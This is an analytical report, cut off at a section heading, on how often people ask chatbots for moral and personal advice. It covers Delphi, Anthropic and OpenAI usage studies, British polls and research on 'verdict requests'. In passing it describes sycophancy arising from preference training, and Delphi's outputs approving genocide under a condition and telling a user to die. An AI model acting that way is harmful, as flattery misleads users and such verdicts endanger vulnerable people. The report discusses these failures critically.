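# Chatbots as everyday moral advisors: how often people ask, and what the advice does to their judgment

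## Moral advice from chatbots and the dispute over building moral machines

Chatbots are conversational AI products, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer requests from the general public. People use them to look things up, draft emails and ask what they ought to do. Well before chatbots began giving moral advice, researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines might make or act on moral judgments, were arguing over whether anyone should build a machine to give it.

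A woman who learns that her friend's partner is cheating might ask a chatbot whether to tell her friend. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* opens with almost the same request as an example of a moral question, one where the course of action bears on our sense of right and wrong. If the chatbot explains how courts in her country treat adultery in a divorce, it has given her information. If it says that she owes her friend the truth, or that the affair is none of her business, it has given her moral advice, which is an answer that says or implies what it would be right or wrong for someone to do. If it says "Wait until her exams are over, then tell her in person," it has given her personal guidance, which is advice on what a particular person should do in her own life, whether or not anyone puts the matter in moral terms.

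Most answers to her question would be both moral advice and personal guidance, but some advice is only one of the two. Advice on which of two job offers to accept is personal guidance and often has no moral content, while an answer on whether eating meat is wrong is moral advice even if the person asking isn't deciding what to eat. The word "should" doesn't reliably mark a moral question. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that "should I do my homework?" can be about one's desires, one's goals or the rules, and that only the question about rules could count as an ethical one. Information can also work as advice, since a list of only the reasons to speak up implies a verdict. So researchers who count personal guidance and researchers who count moral questions are counting different but overlapping sets of conversations.

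### How a chatbot arrives at a verdict

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment in a text. The developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of human writing. Each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a slightly higher probability. The writing includes advice columns, novels, sermons, philosophy and a great many online arguments about who was in the wrong. The model can therefore reproduce how people tend to answer a question about a cheating partner, though nobody has written a rule for the case. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that such a model "basically knows the Internet".

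After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. The developer therefore has people or another AI model compare alternative answers and mark the better one, then trains the model to give the favoured sort of answer more often. Raters' own manners and moral scruples influence their choices. If they tend to like answers that take the asker's side, the training strengthens that habit in the model too. This is one way a chatbot can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant.

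Developers also write down how they want their chatbots to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. These rules can shape a chatbot's answers through human raters who follow them, an AI model that grades answers against them, or standing instructions that the developer places before a conversation. Such a rule can determine whether the woman gets a verdict or a set of considerations to weigh for herself.

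The answer also depends on chance, because the software usually draws each word at random in proportion to the probabilities the model produces. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after her question the model gives a probability of 0.6 to an answer that opens with "Yes", 0.3 to "It depends" and 0.1 to "No". If ten women send the identical question, about six will read "Yes", three "It depends" and one "No". Each later word depends on the words already drawn, so the reasons that follow will tend to fit the opening. Many current models produce working text before the answer, so the random draws that shape the answer start earlier, in that text. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the answer may still vary because a change of wording alters the probabilities and because developers replace their models every few months.

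### Moral agents and moral advisors

Whether such a machine "makes moral judgments" depends on what we require of it. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and restated them with new examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for slave boys as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. For example, an aircraft has an alarm that sounds when it flies too near the ground, and a cash machine must pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical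 information about many situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. A full ethical agent also has features we normally attribute to adult humans, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor thought research should target explicit agents, which he called futuristic in 2007. This report uses "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine whose behaviour is guided by moral considerations that it represents or weighs itself. The term roughly covers Moor's explicit and full agents.

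A chatbot is clearly an ethical-impact agent, since people act on what it tells them. It is also an implicit ethical agent, because developers train it to refuse some requests and add cautions to some answers. Few would call it a full ethical agent. Whether it is an explicit one is harder to settle. It can take a description of almost any situation and return a judgment with reasons, and Moor's wording is broad enough to include a machine that acts "as if it had" general principles, so a chatbot seems to qualify. On a stricter reading, we would need to know that principles inside the model produce its judgments. The training described above does not guarantee this, because it rewards probable text and answers that people like.

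Moor's own test does not settle the matter. He proposed to judge a machine's competence in a given area mainly by whether its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision makers. He was writing before anyone trained machines on people's ratings of their answers. A system trained that way may well produce persuasive justifications whether or not its judgments are good. Moor did allow that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree, and a chatbot probably falls somewhere between the two.

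Moor's field could also include a computer that only advises. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe one in detail in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They start from ordinary failures, such as when a shopper who cares about animal welfare has no time to find out which eggs are really free-range and chooses by the picture on the box. Their advisor would gather the facts, apply moral criteria supplied by the user, and report which option meets them best, perhaps with a ranking of the others. Its advice is always conditional: if these are your principles, then you ought to do this. A user with no worked-out principles could answer questions from which the software would infer some, or could pick a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.

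Giubilini and Savulescu model this machine on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. They keep the last three traits. Their advisor favours nobody unless the user instructs it to, is not swayed by emotion, and gives the same output whenever it applies the same criteria to the same facts. They replace Firth's idea of one correct standpoint for everyone with a set of basic "moral filters", which a panel of moral experts might choose, to stop the machine from advising on acts such as murder or theft. They also expect its advice to be unwelcome at times. A utilitarian told that she should give away half her income can give a third or decide that she is not a utilitarian, and they think either response makes her principles and judgments more coherent.

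In this report, an artificial moral advisor is a machine that tells people what is right, or helps them work it out, and leaves the action to them. The idea of helping people work it out came later in the literature. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, a 2026 paper, cites scholars who want such systems to prompt reflection rather than act as arbiters.

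A chatbot meets the loose definition easily. Against Giubilini and Savulescu's specification it does much worse:

- The woman with the unfaithful friend's partner on her mind need not state any principles, and if she states none, the answer rests on whatever values the training left in the model.
- The developer's written rules do resemble the moral filters, though a company draws them up.
- Their advisor collects facts from the world. A chatbot mostly has her account of events to go on, and in a quarrel that is one side of the story.
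- Sycophancy is a failure of disinterest.
- Random sampling breaks the consistency requirement by design.

A chatbot may count as dispassionate because nobody has shown that it has emotions that could sway it, but it learned from text that people often wrote in anger.

### The question of whether to build them

The dispute over moral machines involves two questions that people often confuse: whether a machine could judge moral matters competently, and whether people should let it if it could. Moor distinguished them with the example of a robot that is perfectly able to choose someone's next meal when she has good reason to prefer choosing for herself. He thought building explicit ethical agents was a coherent project and worth pursuing. Talat and colleagues call models that predict moral judgments from text "unsafe at any accuracy". Chatbots have since raised a third question, whether there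 is still anything to decide now that a general-purpose product gives moral advice to anyone who asks.

### Ask Delphi

This had a precedent a year before ChatGPT. On 14 October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, put a demonstration called Ask Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation or a question, and Delphi returned a few words, such as "It's rude" or "It's okay".

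Delphi was a language model further trained on moral judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), its makers' peer-reviewed account, describes the training data as 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The approach follows a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls sketched in 1951, which collects many people's verdicts on many cases and looks for the pattern without laying down principles first. In the notation of Talat and colleagues, each item pairs a situation *s* with a crowdworker's judgment *j*, and training lowers the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all items. This sum shrinks as the model gives more probability to the judgments people wrote. Talat and colleagues observe that such a model can at best reproduce what a poll of that population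 would have shown at the time.

Delphi did fairly well by this measure, matching the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of the situations held back from training. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, matched 60.2% without examples in the prompt and 82.8% with them. GPT-4, from 2023, matched 79.5% without examples. All of these models are long out of date. Delphi also handled changes of context that reverse a judgment. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The percentages measure only agreement with the crowdworkers, who may have been wrong themselves.

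Delphi's makers wanted this ability mainly for use in other software. AI2 (2021) presented Delphi as an early step in research to make AI systems that deal with people more ethically informed and socially aware. According to Metz (2021), in *Can a machine learn morality?*, the makers hoped for an ethical framework that could be installed in any online service, robot or vehicle. In the terms used above, Delphi was a component for future moral agents, but the public treated it as an advisor or a toy. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports 3 million unique queries within a few weeks, for a site intended primarily for AI researchers, and Metz reports more than 3 million visits. Neither count shows how many people had a real dilemma and how many wanted to see Delphi fail.

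Visitors found that Delphi's answers condemned genocide but approved of it once they added "if it makes everybody happy". Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked about killing one person to save others and got a yes for saving 100 people but a no for saving 101. A software developer asked whether she should die to avoid burdening her friends and family, and the answer was yes.

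AI2 added a disclaimer within days, as Carnegie Council's *Money Can’t Buy You Morality* recounts, and soon afterwards required visitors to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. The researchers also added filters and changed the site's wording from "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* quotes them as saying that neither model nor demo was "intended to be used for providing moral advice for people". Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that it was irrational to see Delphi as a new moral authority, since people also deal with one another in ethically informed ways without becoming authorities over each other. AI2's decision to name the system after an oracle made that comparison harder to accept.

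Talat and colleagues argue that a system that answers "you should" is prescribing, whatever its makers intend, and they reject the defence that Delphi only records what people happen to think. They seem to be right about the output, and a disclaimer changes only what a careful reader does with it. Delphi's makers took mischievous users' questions that the demo had answered wrongly, paid crowdworkers to judge them, and trained a corrected version. In a test of about 8,000 statements that ascribe human rights to various groups of people, the original Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases and the corrected one in 0.7%.

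AI2 could put three checkboxes in front of its website because the site did only one thing. People ask a chatbot the question about the friend's partner in the same window they use for recipes and spreadsheets. By 2025, Jiang and colleagues were writing that millions of people already relied on the output of such systems to help them make decisions.

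## How often people bring personal and moral questions to chatbots

Companies that classify the conversations on their chatbots find that personal questions make up a few percent of all traffic. Polls find that about a fifth of adults or more have asked a chatbot a personal question. These results are compatible, as the arithmetic below will show, but neither method separates moral questions from other personal questions.

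### Personal guidance on Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the count closest to this subject. Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. An automated classifier identified 37,657 of these in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?"

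Anthropic gives this share as roughly 6%, which is correct for the 639,000 conversations left after filtering to one per person (5.9%) but not for the original million (3.8%). Without the filter, someone who opens fifty conversations a week is far more likely to appear several times in a random sample than someone who opens one. The 6% therefore reflects the range of people who use Claude more than the total flow of conversations.

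The classifier then sorted the guidance conversations by subject. Four domains took 76% of them. The right-hand column below multiplies each share by 5.9%.

| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Share of all 639,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Professional and career | 26% | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 24% | 1.4% |

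So about one conversation in 140 was mainly a request for guidance on a relationship.

To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do the grading, and staff checked only a small set of conversations that users had agreed to share. A small error rate can distort a count of something uncommon. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a hundred ordinary conversations, those mistakes would make up about 6,000 of the 37,657 conversations counted.

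Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations through the company's analysis tool. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the categories of answers and their sizes. A badly phrased question can produce categories that misrepresent the conversations, and these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the originals.

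Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed one question's results from the Oxford data from the pilot because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made them misleading. The appendix also warns that Claude will produce a judgment about every conversation if the question requires one. In its hypothetical example, a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running, and Claude decides that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. The guidance study is less open to this error because its first step let the classifier answer that a conversation contained no request for guidance, though its second step forced a choice whenever a conversation covered several subjects.

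### Why the count misses most moral questions

Anthropic's post lists nine domains: ethics, relationships, career, personal development, finance, law, health, parenting and spirituality. It gives no percentage for ethics. According to Dogra (2026), in *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*, the post's chart has no label for ethics. It has "Consumer" instead, which the post's text doesn't mention, and a tenth category, "Other".

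Perhaps Anthropic dropped ethics as a separate domain between writing the list and drawing the chart. If so, conversations mainly about ethics may have ended up in "Other". The nine domains covered 98% of the guidance conversations, which leaves about 2%, or some 750 conversations, for "Other". Chiefly ethical requests for guidance would then make up at most about one in 850 of all the conversations. If the text is right and the chart just left the label out, the maximum share is much higher, because ethics would share the remaining 24% with several other domains.

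Either figure would badly understate how often people ask moral questions, because the study files a conversation that covers several subjects under the most prominent one. The woman who asks whether to tell her friend about the cheating partner has a moral problem about loyalty and honesty, but the classifier would almost certainly file it under relationships. Whether to report a colleague's false expenses would go under career, and whether to move a confused father into a care home against his wishes might go under health. An ethics domain would mostly contain moral questions that have no more concrete subject.

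Anthropic's first filter also excluded questions that ask for objective information or for opinions in general terms, so "Should I stop eating meat?" counts but "Is it wrong to eat meat?" doesn't. The people who ask these two questions may well want the same thing. Someone who is ashamed of what they did is probably more likely than most to ask in general terms.

The study covered only people's personal lives, but moral questions also come up in their work. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot found that in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. When a manager asks for a letter dismissing an employee of twenty years, what the chatbot acknowledges or omits in the letter matters morally, even though the manager isn't asking for personal guidance.

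Many of the 37,657 conversations had little or no moral content, such as the questions Anthropic mentions about medication doses, immigration pathways and credit card debt. The published shares therefore can't show how often people seek moral advice. To measure that, researchers would have to set the classifier to look for moral advice in conversations on any subject.

### Emotional conversations

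A year earlier, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted a narrower category, "affective" conversations, in which people turn to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. These cover advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship, and sexual or romantic roleplay. Of 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025, Anthropic classified 131,484 (2.9%) as affective, after excluding those that were mainly requests to produce content, such as stories or blog posts.

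Most of these people wanted advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that in every category except sexual roleplay, a majority of conversations were also labeled as advice about relationships with others. It seems that people who come to a chatbot because they are lonely usually also ask for advice about someone in their lives.

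The 2025 study's 2.9% and the 2026 study's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that the habit doubled in a year. A question about which pension to choose counts only in the 2026 study, while a lonely person who wants company but doesn't ask for advice counts only in the 2025 study. The 2026 study's relationships domain (0.7% of conversations) is closer in subject to the 2025 study, but it includes only conversations mainly about relationships, whereas the 2025 study could give one conversation several labels.

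The 2025 appendix also reports a test of the classifier, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now well out of date. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had volunteered, and Claude's labels for the type of conversation agreed with theirs 84.3% of the time. The human raters also had trouble separating the categories, since a conversation about a bad week at work could be advice, coaching and counselling at once.

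According to that appendix, no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few heavy users did not produce the result. The low average doesn't show that people ask only once, because someone who asks for advice every evening may still appear only once in a small random sample of a company's conversations.

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 values that Claude expressed in about 300,000 conversations on subjective matters, where a reply needs more than facts. The list goes far beyond morality and includes professional virtues such as clarity. Claude strongly resisted the values the user expressed in about 3% of the conversations. The study suggests that a chatbot conveys values in many conversations where nobody has asked for moral advice, and that it seldom opposes the user's own.

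### Personal questions on ChatGPT

Claude's users are not typical chatbot users, and in 2025 Anthropic described the vast majority of their use as work. ChatGPT has a much larger and more general user base. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified its messages by topic, using a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, according to Grounding Page. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of the total.

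OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages were "Asking" and 40% were "Doing", which means getting the chatbot to produce something, such as a draft, a plan or a program. "Asking" includes questions like how long to boil an egg, so we can infer very little from the 49% about how often people seek personal guidance, and even less about how often they seek moral advice. OpenAI nonetheless takes the large share of asking as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor.

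The other figure is 1.9%, the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* uses it to call the idea that AI is becoming our therapist and companion a myth. This is fair as a statement about proportions, but the figure is a poor guide to how many people ask ChatGPT about their lives. The category is narrow, and questions about health, careers or money probably fall mostly under practical guidance. Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages is a very large number. The data are from 2025 and earlier, so both shares may have changed.

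### What people tell pollsters

Polls count people, including those who don't use chatbots. Four British polls are useful here. The first is Ipsos (2025). The Oxford Internet Institute, a department of Oxford University, describes the second in *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*. The third is in *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), from the price-comparison site Uswitch. The fourth is by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, and I take it from the account in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

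| Poll | When | Whom it asked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 18–20 July 2025 | 2,189 online British adults aged 16–75 | Had ever used AI tools for advice about personal problems or issues | 18% |
| Oxford Internet Institute | December 2025 | 2,000 UK adults | Used language models for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems or help with decisions | 31% of regular users |
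| Uswitch | 17–21 July 2026 | 2,000 UK adults | Had turned to AI for advice | 837 people, about 42% |
| Christian Daily International | Published 22 October 2026 | 2,000 British adults | Use AI chatbots for personal guidance | 21%, and 42% of Generation Z |

The polling firm Opinium ran both of the 2026 polls with samples of the same size, but one result was twice the other. Chance could account for two or three points of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from what each poll counted. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a quarrel has turned to AI for advice, but might not say that she uses it for personal guidance. For the same reason, the increase from 18% in the Ipsos poll to 21% in the Social Market Foundation's is not evidence of growth.

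Ipsos asked, "Which, if any, of the following have you ever used AI tools for?" People could choose several answers. Besides the 18% who had sought advice on personal problems, 11% had used AI as a companion or someone to talk to, 9% as a therapist or counsellor, 8% as a life coach and 7% for advice about romance. Seventy percent chose none of these or didn't know.

None of the poll questions in the table mentions right and wrong, so the polls have the same gap as the company logs. A poll could fill it by asking people whether they had ever asked a chatbot if something they did, or planned to do, was wrong. It would still miss some cases, because many people who ask about a quarrel with their sister don't think of it as a moral question.

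Some of the follow-up results depend on small groups. The Social Market Foundation found that 54% of those who use AI for personal advice thought it more helpful than family and friends, and another 30% thought the two equally helpful. If 21% of 2,000 people use AI this way, the 54% is about 230 people. The group is less likely to include people who tried a chatbot once and found the advice useless. In the Uswitch poll, 23% of those who had turned to AI for advice said it had given them wrong advice that caused a real problem, and 21% of these named a damaged relationship. That is about 40 people, who judged for themselves what had caused the damage.

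The polls agree fairly well when their results are converted to shares of all adults. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week. If the Oxford survey's regular users are roughly that same half, its 31% amounts to about 16% of adults, close to Ipsos's 18%.

### From a share of traffic to a number of people

How many people a week does a figure like 1.9% stand for? The answer depends heavily on whether it is a share of users, conversations or messages. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* gives the totals for mid-2025 as over 700 million weekly users and more than 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 messages per user. The estimate below needs some assumptions:

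- The 1.9% share held in that week, and the classifier made no errors.
- Each user is one person.
- An average conversation contains five messages from the user, which makes 3.6 billion conversations a week.
- A conversation about relationships or personal reflection contains between 3 and 15 messages from the user.
- Someone who has such a conversation has between one and three of them in the week.

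The first two are simplifications, and the last three are guesses.

| If 1.9% were a share of | Weekly amount | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 13 million users | 13 million |
| Conversations | 68 million conversations | 23 to 68 million |
| Messages | 342 million messages, in 23 to 114 million conversations | 8 to 114 million |

Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, so the last row applies. Its low end is 342 million divided by 15 and then by 3, and its high end is 342 million divided by 3. That is about 1% to 16% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The published percentage could therefore reflect a rare habit or a fairly common one, and only OpenAI has the data to narrow the range.

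Claude's 6% is the share of conversations in which people seek guidance, so estimating the share of users who do so takes one less guess. Suppose every user has five conversations a week. If a small group used Claude only for guidance, 6% of users would ask for it in a given week. If nobody asked more than once a week, 30% would. If every conversation had the same independent chance of being about guidance, about 27% would (1 − 0.94⁵). The true share is probably below 27%, because people going through a divorce or an illness tend to come back.

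Personal questions can make up a tiny share of chatbot messages even when a fifth of adults report having asked for such advice. In mid-2025, the average ChatGPT user sent messages at a rate of about 1,350 a year. If five of those were about whether to tell a friend about an affair, and no others were personal, such questions would make up about 0.4% of her messages. She could still truthfully tell Ipsos that she had used AI for advice about a personal problem.

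### Whom people would otherwise have asked

Even a better count of users would not show whom or what the chatbot replaced. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, including family, friends, professionals and digital sources. This is a minimum, since people have little reason to tell a chatbot who else they have talked to. Some told Claude they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead, and it proposes to interview people after they receive guidance.

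The polls don't settle this either. People who say a chatbot was more helpful than their friends may have asked both, or they may be comparing its answer with what they imagine their friends would have said. The woman whose friend's partner was unfaithful might otherwise have asked her sister, who has known the couple for years and could have told her that the friend already suspects. She might also have asked strangers on a forum, or told nobody. Her conversation would look the same in the company's logs in all three cases.

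## Asking for a verdict or asking for help in thinking

Chat logs record how the woman worded her question, though not whom she would have asked instead. She leaves the decision to the chatbot if she types "Should I tell her?" but keeps it for herself if she types "What might happen if I told her, and if I didn't?" Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, built a classification on this difference and applied it to roughly 300,000 messages. They count what they call "oracle" use, or verdict requests, which ask the chatbot to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording itself. The comparison with Delphi only partly holds, because the ancient oracle's answers were so ambiguous that visitors still had to work out what they meant.

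### One dilemma, eight questions

Cheng and colleagues sort personal questions into four tasks: understanding oneself or other people, judging whether something is right or appropriate, choosing what to do, and writing. For each task, they name one role in which the chatbot takes over the judgment and one in which the user keeps it. The table uses their role names, but the questions about the friend's partner are invented.

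| Task | The chatbot supplies the judgment | The user keeps the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Interpreter: "She changes the subject whenever I mention him. Does she already know?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons someone might change the subject when her partner comes up?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong of me to keep quiet?" | Deliberator: "How would people who disagree about keeping quiet each defend their view?" |
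| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I tell her?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and what could each of them lead to?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write her a message saying what I saw." | Editor: "Here's my message to her. Make it gentler." |

Only the questions about judging are openly moral, but the others can have moral stakes too. For example, a chatbot that writes the message also determines how much to reveal and how harshly to describe the partner. Many verdict requests have no moral content, such as asking for a plan for the evening, one of Cheng and colleagues' examples. Their results therefore describe how people ask personal questions in general, and nobody knows how many of those questions were moral.

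The researchers tried not to overcount verdict requests. They put a request for "a good place to start" under Strategist because it doesn't ask for a single answer. They also excluded messages that only describe a situation or a feeling. If the woman writes three paragraphs about the affair and ends with "I feel sick about it", her message doesn't count as a verdict request, even if she is hoping for a verdict.

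Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each message one of the eight roles or marked it "not applicable". Two expert annotators independently labelled a sample of 219 messages, and Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 between the two annotators, and 0.71 and 0.65 between each of them and Gemini.

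The model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. If all nine labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.67 would mean the same label on about 71% of messages, so experts who know the typology well would still disagree on roughly three in ten. Some of these disagreements must be about the task (for example, whether "Is he being unfair?" is a request to interpret or to judge) and don't affect the count of verdict requests, but the kappa doesn't separate them from disagreements that do.

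### How often people ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues first labelled prompts from two existing collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. The researchers kept only English prompts that were personal or subjective, and 18% of these 60,376 prompts fitted one of the eight roles. ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection that was new in 2026, has 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people, and 38% of the prompts fitted one of the roles.

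In both WildChat and ThoughtTrace, over 90% of the questions about understanding and judging were requests for a verdict. The share was much lower for questions about choosing (44% in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace) and writing (56% and 52%).

I think the 90% is less alarming than it looks, because much of it comes from how people ordinarily phrase questions in English. People wondering about a friend's silence ask what it means, and hardly any ask for several possible interpretations. Cheng and colleagues devised the Contextualizer and Deliberator roles as counterparts to the verdict roles, and acknowledged that they might not be common in practice.

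We also can't tell from the wording what someone does with the answer. The woman who asks whether it would be wrong to keep quiet may want something to argue with. A verdict can help people think even if they don't intend to follow it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred.

In ThoughtTrace, men made more verdict requests than women, and people under 34 made more than older people. Both differences remained in a regression that also accounted for education, how often people used AI, and topic.

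### Whether the habit is growing

In WildChat, requests to interpret and requests to judge each grew as a share of personal questions (*r* = 0.55, *p* = 0.04 for both), while the share of requests for options fell (*r* = −0.72, *p* = 0.004). The correlation *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely each share followed a straight line over time.

These shares can change even if nobody asks for more verdicts. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 prompts are personal questions and 10 of those ask for a judgment. If people then stop bringing drafts to edit and the personal questions fall to 50, the same 10 requests rise from 10% to 20% of personal questions. When Cheng and colleagues calculated the shares out of all prompts, only the increase in requests to interpret was still significant (*r* = 0.65, *p* = 0.01). They tested eight roles, and if the tests were independent and nothing had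 changed, at least one would still fall below *p* = 0.05 about a third of the time. WildChat is therefore weak evidence that people asked for more moral judgments over those months.

To get longer histories, the researchers recruited Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations with a chatbot. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. They uploaded their histories to a tool that labelled each message, and sent the researchers the labels without the conversations. The 140,834 messages run from December 2022 to August 2026.

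Among these donors' personal questions, the share of verdict requests rose steadily (*r* = 0.80, *p* < 0.001), led by requests to interpret and to decide. As a share of all messages, verdict requests went from 7.3% in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, but the trend was not significant (*r* = 0.42, *p* = 0.11). The 7.3% is six of only 82 messages, sent by three donors, while the last three months contain 23,714 messages from all 52. Much of the apparent change could come from the other 49 donors joining the data.

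A separate analysis leaves out those early months, which have little data, and covers September 2024 to August 2026. Across all messages, it reports the yearly change in the odds that a message asks for each kind of help.

| Request | Work and learning | Relationships and social life |
|---|---|---|
| Judge something | up 49% | up 31% |
| Decide something | up 35% | no significant change |
| Write something | down 20% | down 59% |

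Judging is the closest of the four tasks to moral advice, so the 31% is the best evidence in the paper that people are asking chatbots for more moral verdicts about their relationships. But the figure comes from 52 people who all regularly used chatbots for personal matters, and a few of the heaviest users could account for much of it.

### What the donors thought they were doing

Before uploading anything, the donors reported which of the eight kinds of help they had used in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the one they used most, when random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Asking the chatbot to decide was fourth in the donors' rankings but first in the logs. Deliberator was second in their rankings but second to last in the logs.

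Cheng and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how often they ask for verdicts. This is probably right, but the survey may have exaggerated the gap because it described the Deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment." Someone who had asked a chatbot how courts divide a house after a divorce could reasonably tick that option, while Gemini would classify the message as factual and exclude it.

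The donors then saw charts of their own use, illustrated with their own messages. Nearly all of them (51) agreed that the analysis was accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One "felt a little gross" about asking what to do more often than asking for help in working it out. Another noticed a habit of handing over decisions mostly when under stress. When asked to compare their use with their ideal, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted, 25 about the right amount, and 4 less.

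That question was about AI use in general, and it came right after charts that divided the donors' messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The researchers avoided mentioning any harms of AI, but few people would be proud to see most of their messages under the first label. When the donors described one change they would make, 19 wanted to rely less on verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did.

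Many donors still wanted some direction from a chatbot. For personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help and 6 towards direction. They asked a chatbot mostly for practical reasons. It was available when they needed it (81%) and faster or easier than asking a person (65%), though 58% also said it felt less judgmental.

### Asking a machine and asking a person

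People also ask their friends "What should I do?", so Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to see whether they ask an AI this more often. Each of 520 Americans chose a real decision they were facing, such as whether to bring up something a friend had done or let it go, and discussed it for six to eight turns. The researchers told 266 of them that their partner was an AI and 254 that it was another participant.

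| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict requests, as a share of messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Participants who made at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Participants who made two or more | 38.3% | 20.5% |
| First messages that were verdict requests | 29.7% | 26.4% |

The "person" was also an AI. Both groups talked to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for the second group the researchers instructed the model to play a human participant and delayed its replies. The two groups were therefore reading different kinds of replies from the second message on. When a model plays a stranger on a survey site, its replies might include details of a personal life or expressions of uncertainty, and people may ask for fewer verdicts because of those replies rather than because they think it is human.

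Only the first messages allow a clean comparison, because nobody had read a reply yet, and the difference between them was not significant (*p* = 0.40). A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a range from about 4 points lower for the AI to 11 points higher, so a moderate effect is still possible. The experiment shows that people ask for more verdicts when they talk to an ordinary chatbot than to one that acts like a human stranger, but it gives little support to the idea that they start out treating the chatbot as a higher authority.

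In the AI group, people who had earlier described AI with a warmer metaphor were more likely to ask for a verdict. Participants who asked for a verdict at least once also changed their leaning on the decision more than those who never did. Cheng and colleagues point out that this may only mean that undecided people ask for verdicts. On average, people's leanings changed by almost the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

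### Chatbots that take sides

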